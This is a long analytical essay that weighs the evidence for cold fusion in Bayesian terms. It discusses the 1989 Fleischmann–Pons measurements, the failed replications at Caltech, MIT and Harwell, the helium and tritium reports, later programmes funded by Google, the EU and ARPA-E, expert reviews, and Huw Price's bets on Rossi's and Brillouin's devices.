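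Fleischmann and Pons offered a gamma-ray spectrum as evidence of neutrons. When hydrogen in the surrounding water captures a neutron from the cell, it emits a gamma ray of 2.22 MeV, and their spectrum had a peak there. Richard Petrasso and others in the MIT group showed in *Nature* that the peak could not come from neutron capture. It was only about 2.5% wide, but a detector of that type blurs such a line to 4% or 5%. A real line would also have a shoulder ending sharply at 1.99 MeV, because some gamma rays scatter out of the detector and leave only part of their energy behind. The spectrum had no such shoulder, and its natural background was far too low for that energy.

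Fleischmann and Pons then published a fuller spectrum and moved the peak to 2.496 MeV, but could not say which reaction would produce it. The MIT group replied that the pair had misidentified a background line from thallium and so had the energy scale wrong. The group put the peak at about 2.8 MeV and blamed a defect in the analyser. Fleischmann and Pons had recorded the new spectrum over a cell that they said was producing 1.7 to 1.8 watts of excess heat, and again over a sink five metres away. The two readings did not differ at 2.22 MeV. The cell was therefore giving off at most about 400 neutrons a second, a hundredth of the rate they had reported and billions of times too few to account for the heat.

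New Energy Times' *On the Allegations of Fraud Against Pons and Fleischmann* accepts that these measurements were wrong, but objects that critics treated the mistake as an explanation for the heat. The objection is fair, because a faulty gamma-ray analyser cannot account for heat measured in a calorimeter. The physicist Josephson (2012), in *Cold fusion*, makes a similar distinction, noting that neither Pons nor Fleischmann was an expert in nuclear measurements. Both were experts in electrochemistry, so the error should raise the estimated chance of a mistake in the heat measurements only a little. It should still count somewhat against those measurements, because it shows that the two men published an important result without adequate checks. The spectrum now has a Bayes factor of about 1 as evidence for neutrons.

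### Neutrons and tritium

Fleischmann and Pons's separate neutron count was three times the background, but their instrument registered only about one in 400,000 of the neutrons they thought the cell was emitting, and they measured the background 50 metres away. The gamma-ray limit contradicts this count. Other searches with better detectors found nothing. *Search for Neutron, Gamma and X-Ray Emissions from Pd/LiOD Electrolytic Cells*, by Jones, Jones and colleagues, reports one of them. Steven Jones, who led that search, had reported a much weaker neutron signal from metals in 1989, so he had no reason to hope for a null result.

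Later reports of neutrons mostly describe levels close to the detection limit. Reports of such small signals are often false, because cosmic rays also produce neutrons and their number varies. Supporters can object that searches in cells without excess heat prove nothing. That objection applies to the MIT group's own null counts, but not to the limit from the Utah cell that supposedly produced excess heat.

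A US Navy laboratory in San Diego has looked for fast particles with CR-39, a plastic in which they leave tracks that show up as pits after etching. It typically found 20,000 to 30,000 tracks when the plastic touched the cathode, and none above background when copper replaced palladium. Shanahan suggested that oxygen or tiny explosions of recombining gas might damage the plastic. In reply, Marwan and colleagues describe a nickel screen with gold on one half. Pits formed only beside the gold, although both halves sat in the same liquid. This is a good control for damage from dissolved oxygen but a weaker one for explosions, which might depend on the metal. A thin plastic film between the cathode and the detector removed about 90% of the tracks at the Navy laboratory and 99.9% in an SRI experiment, which suggests that most of the pits came from something that cannot travel far.

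Tritium is easier to measure because it is radioactive and stays in the liquid for years. Fleischmann and Pons found a rise of 50 to 100 decays a minute per millilitre. However, heavy water always contains some tritium, and electrolysis concentrates it because the lighter isotopes escape as gas more readily. The supplier of MIT's heavy water allowed up to 12,000 decays a minute per millilitre, though the MIT group measured only about 100. A rise as small as the one Fleischmann and Pons found is therefore weak evidence of fusion.

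Some later tritium claims are much larger. In the Journal of Condensed Matter Nuclear Science, Storms and Grimshaw cite one study reporting 200,000 times the background level and another reporting 2 × 10¹⁶ atoms. Enrichment cannot produce a factor of 200,000, so the realistic alternatives to a nuclear source are contamination, measurement error or fraud. These reports might be a good reason to suspect some nuclear process, but they do not directly support the heat claims. Making 2 × 10¹⁶ tritium atoms by the known reaction would release about 13 kilojoules, or one watt for under four hours. Storms and Grimshaw accept that there is too little tritium to explain the heat. They also accept that the cells produce 10,000 to a billion times fewer neutrons than tritium atoms, although the known reactions make about equal numbers of each.

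### Heat and helium

If deuterons fuse into helium-4 and release all the energy as heat, a cell should make 2.6 × 10¹¹ helium atoms a second for each watt. Miles looked for this helium in the gas from the China Lake cells. According to Marwan and colleagues, 18 of 21 cells with excess heat also had excess helium, and none of 12 control cells had either. They put the odds against chance at 750,000 to 1, which is about right, because 18 helium detections scattered at random among 33 cells would all land in the 21 with excess heat about once in 780,000 times.

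But this calculation excludes only chance, not contamination by air, which contains 5.2 parts per million of helium. In a cell running at 1 amp and producing 1 watt of excess heat, the new helium would make up only about 0.06 parts per million of the escaping gas, about as much as a sample would contain if 1% of it were air. At 0.1 watts, 0.1% of air would be enough. Miles's group took care to keep air out, and leaks could explain the pattern only if more air got into the samples from the hot cells. That could happen if those cells ran longer, or if the experimenters handled their samples differently. Shanahan complains that the reports give only the helium levels, without the nitrogen or neon levels that would reveal air. He also describes W. Brian Clarke's analysis of four samples that cold fusion researchers had supplied. Clarke found massive air leaks, the same problem that had misled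 Paneth and Peters, and no helium beyond what the leaks would bring in.

The amount of helium is only weak evidence for fusion. Miles's cells gave 10¹¹ to 10¹² atoms per second per watt, a range that includes the value expected from fusion but spans a factor of ten. If contamination could have produced any amount within a thousandfold range, with each factor of ten equally likely, it would have matched this well about a third of the time, so the agreement multiplies the odds of fusion by only about 3.

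The air objection is weaker against an SRI experiment in which McKubre's group sealed deuterium gas in metal vessels with palladium on carbon, following a recipe by L. C. Case. Helium in one vessel rose to about twice the level in air, which a leak of ordinary air could not cause. The increase was slow at first and then steady, while a leak would be fastest at the start. Heat and helium rose together at about 31 ± 13 MeV per helium atom, consistent with the expected 24 MeV. Shanahan suggested that the laboratory's air might have contained extra helium from other work, and asked why the helium later fell. Marwan and colleagues answered that the group had measured the room air with every sample, and that carbon absorbs some helium.

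The first answer is good. The second raises another possibility, since carbon that can take up helium might also release helium it had absorbed earlier. Enough runs with fresh carbon and ordinary hydrogen could test this.

Shanahan also argues that one of Storms's plots shows no relation between heat and helium, with a correlation of only about 0.1 once one outlier is removed. This seems to be the plot that Storms and Grimshaw reprinted, which shows helium per unit of energy against power. If so, the objection fails, because the plot should be flat if each unit of energy comes with the same amount of helium.

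Measuring helium in the palladium itself could provide a cleaner test, because a small leak in the gas line would not matter. Helium made inside the metal hardly moves, and the MIT group could detect 4 × 10¹¹ atoms per cubic centimetre by melting a sample. A cathode that made one watt per cubic centimetre for 250 hours would have produced about 2 × 10¹⁷ atoms per cubic centimetre. Storms and Grimshaw think at least half of the helium usually stays in the cathode. Even if 99% escaped, the rest would be thousands of times above the detection limit.

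### How the evidence combines

The 184 reports of excess heat are not independent. Those from open cells all assume that the gases escape, and most of the electrolytic ones are open to the same possible effects on the surface of a contaminated cathode. Marwan and colleagues argue that the SRI and China Lake results must be real because two kinds of calorimeter showed similar delays, current thresholds and dependence on the source of the palladium. This agreement makes an instrument fault less likely, but an ordinary chemical process on the electrode would also depend on current, time and palladium, so the pattern does not distinguish it from fusion.

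Heat, tritium and helium require different instruments with different faults, so their Bayes factors can multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that possible errors limit each of the three to a Bayes factor of 10. Together they would raise the odds by a factor of 1,000. With a prior of 1 in a million, as when Huizenga's three miracles are independent, the posterior would be 0.1%. With a prior of 1 in 2,500, as when one process explains all three miracles, it would be about 29%.

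Those figures are generous. A process that turns deuterium into helium and heat gives little reason to expect tritium, so the tritium reports should get a smaller factor. The various reports relied on different instruments, but they aren't fully independent, because a fairly small community produced most of them, often sharing samples and methods. Few of its members published their blanks. If these problems limit the combined factor to 50, the 1 in 2,500 rises to about 2%, before counting the laboratories that found nothing.

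## Cold fusion: the attempts to repeat the experiment

Some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world tried to repeat the Utah experiment in 1989 and found no effect. How much their failures count against cold fusion depends on how closely their cells matched those in Utah, how many cells they ran, and how small an effect they could have detected.

### Caltech

Two postdoctoral chemists at Caltech built their first cell the day after the announcement, working from a newspaper story that did not name the electrolyte, the dissolved substance that lets the water carry a current. They guessed perchloric acid and, a few days later, lithium perchlorate, both wrong. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes how the group built new cells whenever a fact or rumour arrived by phone or fax. The group learned that the electrolyte was lithium deuteroxide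 when a copy of the Utah paper arrived, about a week after the announcement. In April someone heard that the palladium had to be cast from molten metal, so the group melted some overnight in a geologist's furnace, but Fleischmann and Pons turned out to have used ordinary extruded wire.

Nathan Lewis led the effort, which grew to about 20 people, including nuclear astrophysicists with a neutron detector 100,000 times as sensitive as Utah's. One cell matched the Utah description in its electrolyte, electrode shape, current density and amount of palladium, and ran for more than 450 hours. To check the heat measurements, the group also copied Pons's cell from newspaper photographs, using his finger for scale. Thermometers at several points in the copy showed that some parts of the liquid were warmer than others, even with gas bubbling hard through it.

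Lewis and colleagues reported in *Searches for low-temperature nuclear fusion of deuterium in palladium* (1989) that they had found no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium with any of their electrolytes or ways of preparing the metal. They did see several false signals, including an apparent burst of neutrons caused by a faulty connector and a sudden rise in a cell's temperature reading caused by a dying thermometer battery. A hurried laboratory that wanted a positive result might have reported either as evidence of fusion.

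Lewis presented the findings on 1 May at a meeting in Baltimore. According to the American Physical Society's *Press Release for Special Sessions on Cold Fusion* (1989), nearly forty speakers offered very little support for the Utah claim, and Fleischmann and Pons had declined to attend. Douglas Morrison, a physicist at CERN, told the meeting that Western Europe was reporting failures, while Brazil, India and every Soviet or Chinese laboratory that had announced results were reporting successes. Stephen Kellogg, one of the Caltech physicists, thought that laboratories in those countries must also have had failures and kept quiet about them.

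### MIT and Harwell

The MIT group, whose criticisms of the Utah calorimetry and gamma-ray spectrum were damaging, ran two rounds of its own experiments. It began the first within days, using a crude calorimeter that could detect about 0.3 watts of excess heat. The Utah figures predicted at least 1.1 watts from cathodes of the size it used. For the second round, Albagli and colleagues ran two matched cells, one with heavy water and one with ordinary water, for about 200 hours. The Utah figures predicted 79 milliwatts of excess heat from the heavy-water cell, and the improved calorimeter could detect 40. Neither round showed any excess heat. In the first round, the neutron detector could have registered as few as 19 neutrons a second from the nearest cell, while the Utah figures implied about 26,000.

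David Williams led the British effort at Harwell, the country's main atomic research laboratory, with advice from Fleischmann. The team ran 16 cells of the Utah type for more than 40 days. The UK Parliament's *Cold Fusion Harwell* records that by July 1989 the government had told MPs the work had ended because it had shown no evidence of fusion.

Many of the other failed attempts in 1989 tested only for radiation. A US Department of Energy laboratory told the Energy Research Advisory Board that it had found no neutrons, gamma rays or X-rays from its palladium cells, but that it had done no calorimetry. *Upper limits on neutron and γ-ray emission from cold fusion* (1989) put neutron emission about a million times lower than Fleischmann and Pons had reported. Such results are strong evidence against the Utah neutron claim, which had other problems, but little evidence against a process that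 makes heat without neutrons.

### Did the failures hide heat?

Supporters have reanalysed the published data from Caltech, MIT and Harwell and think all three sets show excess heat. Steven Krivit's *Analysis of 1989 Experiments That Allegedly Disproved "Cold Fusion"* collects their arguments. Krivit edits New Energy Times, so the selection is partisan, but some of the points are good.

The Caltech dispute is about a calibration constant, the number of degrees each watt warms the cell. At the start of the experiment, it was 14.0 °C per watt. One cell later settled 9.39 °C above its bath while taking in 0.595 watts. Melvin Miles and Benjamin Bush of China Lake used the starting constant to calculate that the cell was giving off 0.671 watts. They concluded that it had 0.076 watts of excess heat, or about 1 watt per cubic centimetre of palladium. The Caltech group had assumed that there was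 no excess heat and that the constant had risen, to as much as 15.9 °C per watt.

The temperature readings fit either account, but this argument could also hurt the supporters' case. Caltech saw excess heat and missed it if a constant cannot drift by 13% for ordinary reasons, but if it can, many reports of excess heat from open cells are worthless. Running an ordinary-water cell in the same way could decide between the two accounts, because its constant should drift only if the cause is ordinary.

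The dispute over the MIT experiment is about how the group corrected for drift caused by loss of liquid. The group fitted a straight line to the drift and subtracted it. Mitchell Swartz, who compared the published curve with an earlier version, says this hid heat in the heavy-water cell. Subtracting a fitted line does remove any steady excess along with the drift, so the corrected curve could show only heat that came and went. The better evidence is the direct comparison of the two cells near the end of the run, when their heat output agreed to within 40 milliwatts.

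Miles and Bush put the uncertainty of the Harwell calorimetry at ±15%. Michael Melich and Wilford Hansen, who obtained Harwell's raw data, found more than ten periods in one heavy-water cell when there might have been an unexplained source or store of energy. These periods justify re-examining that cell, but searching 16 noisy records for anything unusual will nearly always find something.

Not every careful attempt in 1989 failed. Melich and Hansen also describe an experiment at the oil company Amoco that used a closed cell in a flow calorimeter. The cell produced heat at 100 to 1,000 times the instrument's error, and tritium in the liquid rose from about 2.5 to 7.4 picocuries per millilitre. The Amoco team noted that it would have seen nothing if it had stopped within a month. MIT's second round lasted just over a week and Caltech's long run less than three weeks, though Harwell's 40-day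 run would have been long enough. Amoco kept its report private, so outsiders had little chance to find faults in it.

### Were they replications?

Messinger and colleagues argue that nearly all the 1989 attempts fell short of being replications because the experimenters lacked a full protocol. Fleischmann and Pons had written that full experimental details would appear elsewhere. Peter Hagelstein told Messinger and colleagues that the best early description was probably in the Utah patent application, which became public about a year after the announcement, and that even this left out much of what one would need to repeat the experiment.

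The Caltech story shows that they are right about the first weeks, because a cell with the wrong electrolyte tests very little. But by late April the Caltech and MIT groups had the paper, and the MIT group also used what Fleischmann and Pons had said at scientific meetings. Harwell had Fleischmann's advice. These later attempts were approximate replications, and it is hard to see what more the three groups could have done with the information available.

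The objection also applies to the positive results. Hagelstein says that the groups reporting them used their own versions of the experiment, mostly without a proper description. If a cell that differs from Utah's in unknown ways cannot count against the claim when it produces no excess heat, it should not count for the claim when it does. Treating the positive results as evidence that the effect is robust would make the negative results hard to dismiss.

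One group avoided the problem of the missing recipe by testing Pons's own cells. Salamon, Wrenn and colleagues (1990), in *Limits on the Emission of Neutrons, (Gamma)-Rays, Electrons and Protons*, placed gamma-ray detectors in Pons's laboratory at Utah and watched the cells almost continuously for five weeks. The several inches of water around each cell would have slowed any neutrons until hydrogen captured them and gave off gamma rays. The team found no sign of fusion, and set upper limits on the power from known fusion reactions that ranged from a trillionth to a millionth of a watt. Even the smallest excess heat in the 1989 paper, 7.5 milliwatts, is thousands of times greater than the highest of these limits. A supporter can still answer that the cells may have made no heat in those weeks, or that the process emits nothing a gamma-ray detector would notice.

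### How many dead cathodes?

Messinger and colleagues, citing Hagelstein, point out that MIT, whose failure to repeat the experiment became famous, tested only one cathode. At the 10–20% success rate that Fleischmann and Pons reportedly gave, a single cathode would probably have shown nothing even if the effect was real.

The table gives illustrative values for the factor by which a run of dead cathodes multiplies the odds that the effect is real, if the attempts are independent and the false-report rate, e, is 0.02.

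| Dead cathodes | r = 0.10 | r = 0.15 | r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 0.08 | 0.014 | 0.002 |

With a hit rate, r, of 0.15, one dead cathode is almost no evidence, as Hagelstein says, but thirty cut the odds to about a seventieth of what they were. The count of one also applies only to the heavy-water cell in MIT's second round. In its first round, the group used four sections of a palladium rod and some wire, which adds at least five cathodes, though it tested them with a poorer calorimeter. Harwell ran 16 cells, some of them presumably controls with ordinary water. The Caltech accounts mention precise heat measurements on many cell designs but give no total, so thirty is a plausible number for the three laboratories together.

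How much the failed attempts count against cold fusion depends on how often the experiment should work if the effect is real. According to a 1989 newsletter by Morrison, John Appleby of Texas A&M claimed that 80% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the failure of Harwell's 16 cells alone would reduce the odds that cold fusion is real by a factor of about 100 billion. Anyone who defends cold fusion against the failures of 1989 has to reject Appleby's figure.

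The strongest reply is that the thirty failures were not independent. MIT's second-round cathodes held about 0.75 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, those at the Department of Energy laboratory 0.7 to 0.8, and Caltech's about the same. If the effect needs 0.85 or more, none of these cells could have shown it. The failures may therefore share a cause, as with the groups that bought palladium from one supplier. If there is a 50% chance that all thirty cells fell below a threshold, their failures only halve the odds that the effect is real. The calculation that combined heat, tritium and helium raised a prior of 1 in 2,500 to about 2%. Thirty independent failures would reduce this to about 0.03%, but thirty that may share a cause would reduce it only to about 1%.

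### Lonchampt's exact copy

In a 2008 article that Messinger and colleagues quote, Michael McKubre, who ran the SRI experiments, complained that people in the field had also neglected exact replication. He knew of only one attempt to copy the original experiment faithfully, which a team of engineers led by Lonchampt reported in 1996. The team set out to reproduce the Utah experiments exactly, to master them before changing anything.

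They judged the Utah calorimeter simple and accurate, with an error of at most 1% of the input power. They reported that the excess heat rose with temperature, from between 0 and 5% of the input below 70 °C to about 10% between 70 and 99 °C and up to 150% at the boiling point.

These figures give supporters a better explanation of the early failures than a missing recipe. MIT's cell ran at about 46 °C on roughly half a watt. An excess of 5% would have been about 25 milliwatts, below the calorimeter's 40-milliwatt detection limit. At Harwell, an uncertainty of 15% would have hidden the excess Lonchampt reported at temperatures up to boiling point. But the 1989 paper implied an excess of 79 milliwatts for the MIT cell, about three times as much. Anyone who uses Lonchampt's figures to explain the failures has to accept that the original claim was exaggerated.

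The largest figure is also the least secure, because a boiling cell can lose liquid as droplets. Copying an experiment exactly also copies its faults. The same calorimeter and equations should give the same wrong answer in France as in Utah, just as OPERA's second run repeated the error of its first. An exact copy is the best way to test whether a recipe reliably gives a certain reading, but testing whether the reading is really heat takes a different instrument. Ideally, a laboratory would use both instruments on the same cell.

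### Google's programme

In 2015 Google began paying for a new investigation of cold fusion, led by the venture capitalist Matt Trevithick. Google funded about 12 projects and some 30 researchers at several institutions, and kept the work confidential until 2019. The scientists included sceptics and people with no settled view. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, said that before 2015 he had not known enough about cold fusion to have an opinion.

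*Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (Berlinguette, Chiang and colleagues, 2019) reported no evidence of the effect. The teams tried to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters consider necessary, but could not make stable samples at the highest concentrations. They fired pulses of deuterium ions at palladium, a method reported to have produced tritium in the 1990s, and found no tritium. They also heated metal powders with hydrogen, a newer recipe that some supporters favour, and saw no excess heat in 420 tests.

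The powder result is the most informative of the three. None of the 420 tests produced unexplained heat, so the rate of such reports was probably below 0.7%, at 95% confidence. This limits how often those powders could produce unexplained heat under those conditions. It also shows that a careful team can keep its false-report rate very low, at least after tracking down its ordinary errors. If other groups report heat far more often from similar powders, they are either preparing the experiment more effectively or measuring heat less accurately.

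The palladium result is much weaker evidence about cold fusion. Suppose a reader gives the effect a 2% chance of being real and thinks there was a 10% chance that the Google samples met the right conditions. By Strevens's formula, the failure lowers the 2% only to 1.8%. Berlinguette and colleagues similarly concluded that continued scepticism was justified, but that the dismissal in 1989 was perhaps premature because nobody had credibly produced the conditions. That is a little too generous to cold fusion, since the SRI group and Green and Quickenden had both passed the supposed loading threshold, and heat did not reliably follow.

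Messinger and colleagues complain that Google's teams called their experiments replications without having a full protocol either, and would rather call them "independent approximations". They have a point about the label, but if after 30 years nobody can write down a protocol that outsiders could follow, the fault lies with the claim, not with those who tried to test it.

### The European projects and ARPA-E

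Google's involvement made the subject more respectable, and public money followed. The European Union funded two projects from 2020 to 2024. HERMES received almost €4 million to study deuterium-loaded palladium at room temperature and somewhat above. CleanHME, coordinated from Szczecin, received €5.7 million to develop a theory of what it called hydrogen–metal energy and to build a compact reactor. Messinger and colleagues consider CleanHME by far the more productive. Its best-known result is the electron-positron decay that Dubey, Czerski and colleagues reported. That result came from a beam experiment, so it does not show that a compact reactor would work.

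The US Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E), a branch of the Department of Energy that funds risky research, held a workshop in October 2021. The agency noted that after more than 30 years nobody had a widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. It blamed a stalemate in which researchers could not get funding without convincing evidence, which they needed funding to produce. ARPA-E then gave about $10 million to eight projects at universities, small companies and a national laboratory. It also paid radiation experts at the University of Michigan and materials analysts at Texas Tech University to help the others. The agency aimed either to establish one repeatable experiment or to rule the effect out.

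The agency allowed heat measurements but gave priority to detecting neutrons, gamma rays and charged particles in real time. Calorimeters drift, and measuring unexplained heat does not identify its source. Nuclear particles can come only from a nuclear source, and physicists know how to measure the background and check one detector against another.

This choice has a drawback. As an illustration, suppose that a working recipe would show heat 80% of the time and that calorimetry falsely reports heat 10% of the time. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the recipe works by 8, and a negative one multiplies them by 0.22. Suppose also that the process rarely gives off radiation, so good detectors would see some only 5% of the time, and that they raise a false alarm once in 1,000 tries. A positive result then multiplies the odds by 50, but a negative one only by 0.95. Radiation detectors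 are therefore the better choice for an agency that wants one result sceptics will believe, but they are poorly suited to ruling out the Utah claim, which was always that the heat comes almost without radiation.

The main result so far is Karahadian and colleagues' work on bombarded foils. Messinger and colleagues cite it as evidence that the programme has succeeded, though two of the three belong to a team the programme funds. The result supports the weak claim that metals can speed up fusion, but it does not support the claim about heat.

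### Thirty-seven years

In 2026 Messinger and colleagues wrote that the field was still looking for a reference experiment that any competent laboratory could repeat. They mention that a company could also settle the question by selling a device that plainly works. Clean Planet, a Japanese company founded in 2012, has been developing boilers with the manufacturer Miura since 2021 and won a billion yen from the Tokyo government in 2025. Its researchers work with thin metal layers and hydrogen gas, so even a working boiler would not show that Fleischmann and Pons had measured their cells correctly.

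Price argues that a failure to replicate can never be more than provisional. That is true, but it doesn't settle how much 37 years of failure should count. An effect can be demonstrated even if it doesn't appear every time. If it appears in 15% of cells and false reports in 2%, a laboratory can tell the two apart by running enough cells. The table shows roughly how many heavy-water cells it would take, on average, to multiply the odds by a million if the effect is real. The third column is a guess at the chance that someone would have done this convincingly by now, and the last shows how the absence of such a result changes the odds. All the figures are illustrative.

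| Hit rate (r) | Cells needed | Chance of a demonstration by now | Absence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 11 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 77 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 850 | 10% | 0.9 |

At the hit rate Fleischmann and Pons reportedly gave, a laboratory would need about 77 heavy-water cells, plus about 150 blanks to show that its false-report rate was below 2%. With 20 calorimeters and a month for each cell, this would take about a year. The calculation assumes that no shared fault affects only the heavy-water cells, so the laboratory would need more than one kind of calorimeter.

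Supporters can argue that ridicule kept money and talent away, which is a good reason to use lower values in the third column for the 1990s. That argument is weaker for the years since 2012, when a donor gave $5.5 million for a cold fusion laboratory at the University of Missouri. Google, the European Union and ARPA-E have all paid for work since then. Supporters who say the effect nearly always appears once the palladium holds enough deuterium are in the worst position, because they belong in the top row.

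If a supporter assumes a hit rate of only 0.05, the long wait hardly counts against cold fusion, but the scattered successes are then weak evidence for it too.

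## Expert panels, bets and calculated probabilities on cold fusion

Few people have time to read hundreds of calorimetry papers, so most take their view of cold fusion from someone who has. An expert's verdict is evidence, but a reader who has already taken the failed replications and the theory into account should give weight only to what else the expert knew.

### The Department of Energy reviews

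The US Department of Energy has sought outside advice on cold fusion twice. In April 1989 the Secretary of Energy, James Watkins, asked the Energy Research Advisory Board to set up the panel that Huizenga and Ramsey chaired. Its members visited several laboratories involved and delivered an interim report in July and a final one in November. They did not find the evidence for a new nuclear process persuasive. They advised against special programmes or research centres for cold fusion, but were sympathetic to modest support for well-focused experiments through the usual funding channels.

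In 2004 the US Department of Energy reviewed cold fusion again at the request of a group of researchers that included Hagelstein and McKubre. The group summarized what it considered the best evidence. Nine reviewers sent in comments on the summary, and another nine spent a day listening to presentations and asking questions.

The 18 reviewers split about evenly on whether some cells gave off more power than ordinary chemistry could explain. About two-thirds did not think the evidence showed nuclear reactions, one found it convincing, and the rest were "somewhat convinced". Many complained of poor experimental design, documentation and control of background signals. The department described the conclusions as similar to those of 1989, though supporters including Storms and Grimshaw thought the tone less extreme. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that funding agencies should consider individual,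 well-designed proposals. Price notes that some researchers say funding remained as hard to get as before.

McKubre later said that the nine who met in person were almost uniformly positive. If he was right, some of them must have been positive about something other than nuclear reactions, perhaps the heat or funding more work, because only about six of the 18 were even somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions had occurred. If they were more positive than the other nine, a day of questions may have cleared up misunderstandings, or they may have been easier to persuade in a room with enthusiastic researchers and no opposing speakers.

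The 18 reviewers in 2004 all judged the same selection of evidence, so their votes were not independent, and applying the formula for positive and negative attempts to them gives a Bayes factor too far from 1. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer would be at least somewhat convinced 60% of the time if the effect were real and 20% of the time if it were not. By the formula, 6 convinced reviewers out of 18 would then count about 6 to 1 against cold fusion. If a false effect would convince reviewers only 10% of the time, the same split would count nearly 3 to 1 in favour. For a reader who has already weighed the SRI experiments and the helium measurements, the 2004 review changes little. It is more useful as evidence that informed people can disagree about cold fusion.

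Other official assessments also reached different conclusions. In a 2009 forecast, the US Defense Intelligence Agency said the research had produced evidence that nuclear reactions "may be occurring under conditions not previously believed possible". In a later survey for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Naval Research Laboratory reviewed the work done since 2004 and judged that it was premature to increase investment. In 2018 Hasvold, an electrochemist at the Norwegian Defence Research Institute, concluded in a 45-page report that the effect was real.

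These assessments conflict less than they seem to. An intelligence agency has to warn of things that might be happening, while a laboratory advising on budgets has to say whether money would be well spent. Someone who thought cold fusion 5% likely could have written either document. Hasvold's verdict does conflict with the others. He argued that the only alternative was to believe in a conspiracy of independent researchers, but honest groups that share a method can all make the same mistake.

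### Standards of proof

In a 2008 conference talk, *Public-Interest and Level-of-Evidence Considerations in Cold Fusion Public Policy*, Thomas Grimshaw of the University of Texas, Storms's co-author, suggested rating the evidence for cold fusion by the three main standards of proof in American law. He took "preponderance of evidence", the usual standard in civil cases, to mean a probability of 50% or higher, "clear and convincing evidence" to mean 70% to 75%, and "beyond a reasonable doubt", the criminal standard, to mean approaching 90%. He thought the evidence for excess heat met at least the civil standard and arguably the middle one, but probably not the criminal one.

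The scale makes people state a posterior probability, which most participants in the dispute have not done, but it gives no method for calculating one. Suppose a reader gives excess heat a prior of 1 in 1,000. Evidence with a Bayes factor of about 1,000 would bring it to the civil standard, and another factor of nine would take it to 90%. Most of the evidence is therefore needed just to reach the bottom of the scale, and how much is needed depends on the prior and the chance of error. Grimshaw based his grade on the early confirmations, the large number of later ones and a few especially impressive experiments. These are all positive results, and leaving out the failures makes the probability too high.

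Dennis Cravens and Dennis Letts gave a higher grade the same year. In an abstract in the International Conference on Condensed Matter Nuclear Science's *Agenda and Abstracts* (2008), they reported on 167 papers about heat from electrochemical cells, published between 1989 and 2007. They identified four criteria for a successful experiment:

- loading the palladium slowly, to more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom
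- using suitable materials and keeping the surface in a favourable condition
- loading at less than 25 milliamps per square centimetre, then running at more than 250
- disturbing the cell so that the deuterium keeps moving in the metal

They said every published failure had missed at least one of these criteria. They added that statistical and Bayesian studies showed that success correlated with meeting the criteria and that the heat was real "beyond a reasonable doubt".

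Every failed experiment missed at least one of the four criteria, but this is very weak evidence that the criteria matter. If they were unrelated to heat, and experimenters happened to meet each one independently half the time, about 94% of both failures and successes would still have missed at least one. The share of successful experiments that met all four is more informative. In the original Utah results, six of the nine excess-heat figures came from current densities of 8 or 64 milliamps per square centimetre, far below the 250 that Cravens and Letts require. Either that current density is not necessary, or most of the results that started the field were errors.

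A correlation between the criteria and the heat could still be real, but it has the weakness of any rule drawn up after the results are known. Whether an experimenter showed "demonstrated care" over a surface is a matter of opinion, and a judge who knows that the cell produced no heat will more easily find carelessness. Ideally, people who had never read the descriptions of the 167 experiments would judge them with the results removed. Even a correlation that survived this test would not show that the heat was nuclear, because errors in calorimetry can also grow with the current.

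In 2010, Storms and Grimshaw judged cold fusion against 27 criteria taken from three well-known sceptics: the chemist Irving Langmuir, Carl Sagan and the science writer Michael Shermer. They concluded that it met the requirements for legitimate science. Such checklists help to decide whether people are doing science, but scientists who follow every rule can still be wrong about what they have found.

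### The dinner bet

Price has done more than anyone else in the dispute to state his beliefs in a form that events could contradict. In 2011 a physicist friend joked on Facebook about how many laws of physics people were breaking in Italy. The OPERA experiment had reported faster-than-light neutrinos, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, said that his "E-Cat" reactor produced commercially useful heat from nickel and ordinary hydrogen. Price and his friend bet a dinner on which claim was less improbable. The friend would pay if Rossi's claim was genuine, Price would pay if the neutrino result held up, and they would split the bill if both claims were false, which they thought highly likely.

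The two men agreed about the physics, so they had similar priors, but they disagreed about the false-report rate. The friend trusted a team of respected scientists over a lone engineer with a chequered past, while Price thought the physics mattered more. As an illustration, a prior of 1 in a million and a 1% chance of error put OPERA's claim at about 1 in 10,000 at best. A prior of 1 in 1,000 for Rossi's device, and a 50% chance that an inventor like him would announce such a device even if it did not work, put his claim at about 1 in 500. With these numbers Price was right to prefer Rossi's claim, even though the announcement was almost worthless as evidence. Both claims were still very probably false, so the most likely outcome by far was a split bill.

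OPERA found its loose fibre within months, but Rossi's claim lasted much longer, and for several years the evidence for it seemed to improve. Swedish and Italian physicists tested one of his devices in 2013 and again for a month in 2014, and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain. Experimenters in Russia and China reported similar results. Rossi obtained a US patent, and Industrial Heat, a company led by the investor Tom Darden, licensed the technology and ran a year-long trial of a one-megawatt plant in Florida. The mathematicians David Bailey (not the physicist who compared 41,000 measurements) and Jonathan Borwein thought fraud or a large, persistent error was increasingly unlikely. Late in 2015 Price wrote that the field would probably become mainstream soon.

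The expert validating the Florida trial reported many times more heat out than energy in, but Industrial Heat did not believe the result and refused to pay an $89 million success fee. Rossi sued, then settled out of court in 2017. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm that November and was not impressed. By 2019 he accepted that Rossi had not produced convincing evidence, and wrote that there were also signs of dishonesty in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat.

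Much of the accumulating evidence was not independent, because it came through Rossi. The physicists tested a device that Rossi had supplied, so any flaw or trick in it would have affected all their reports. The experimenters in Russia and China worked from details in one of those reports. The patent and the investment showed that other people had found the claim believable. Someone who multiplied all these together as independent confirmations would have become nearly certain of the claim, although there was hardly more evidence for it than in 2011.

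### Eighty per cent

After his 2015 article, Price also made bets with several critics, at long odds. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or the Californian company Brillouin Energy had produced "fairly convincing evidence" of substantial excess heat, which the bettors defined as a probability above 50%. If they could not agree, three judges would decide. When the three years were up, Price thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had succeeded. Francis Tanzella of SRI had tested its reactors and reported excess heat that grew from a few milliwatts in 2016 to several watts in 2018. The company claimed about 50 watts.

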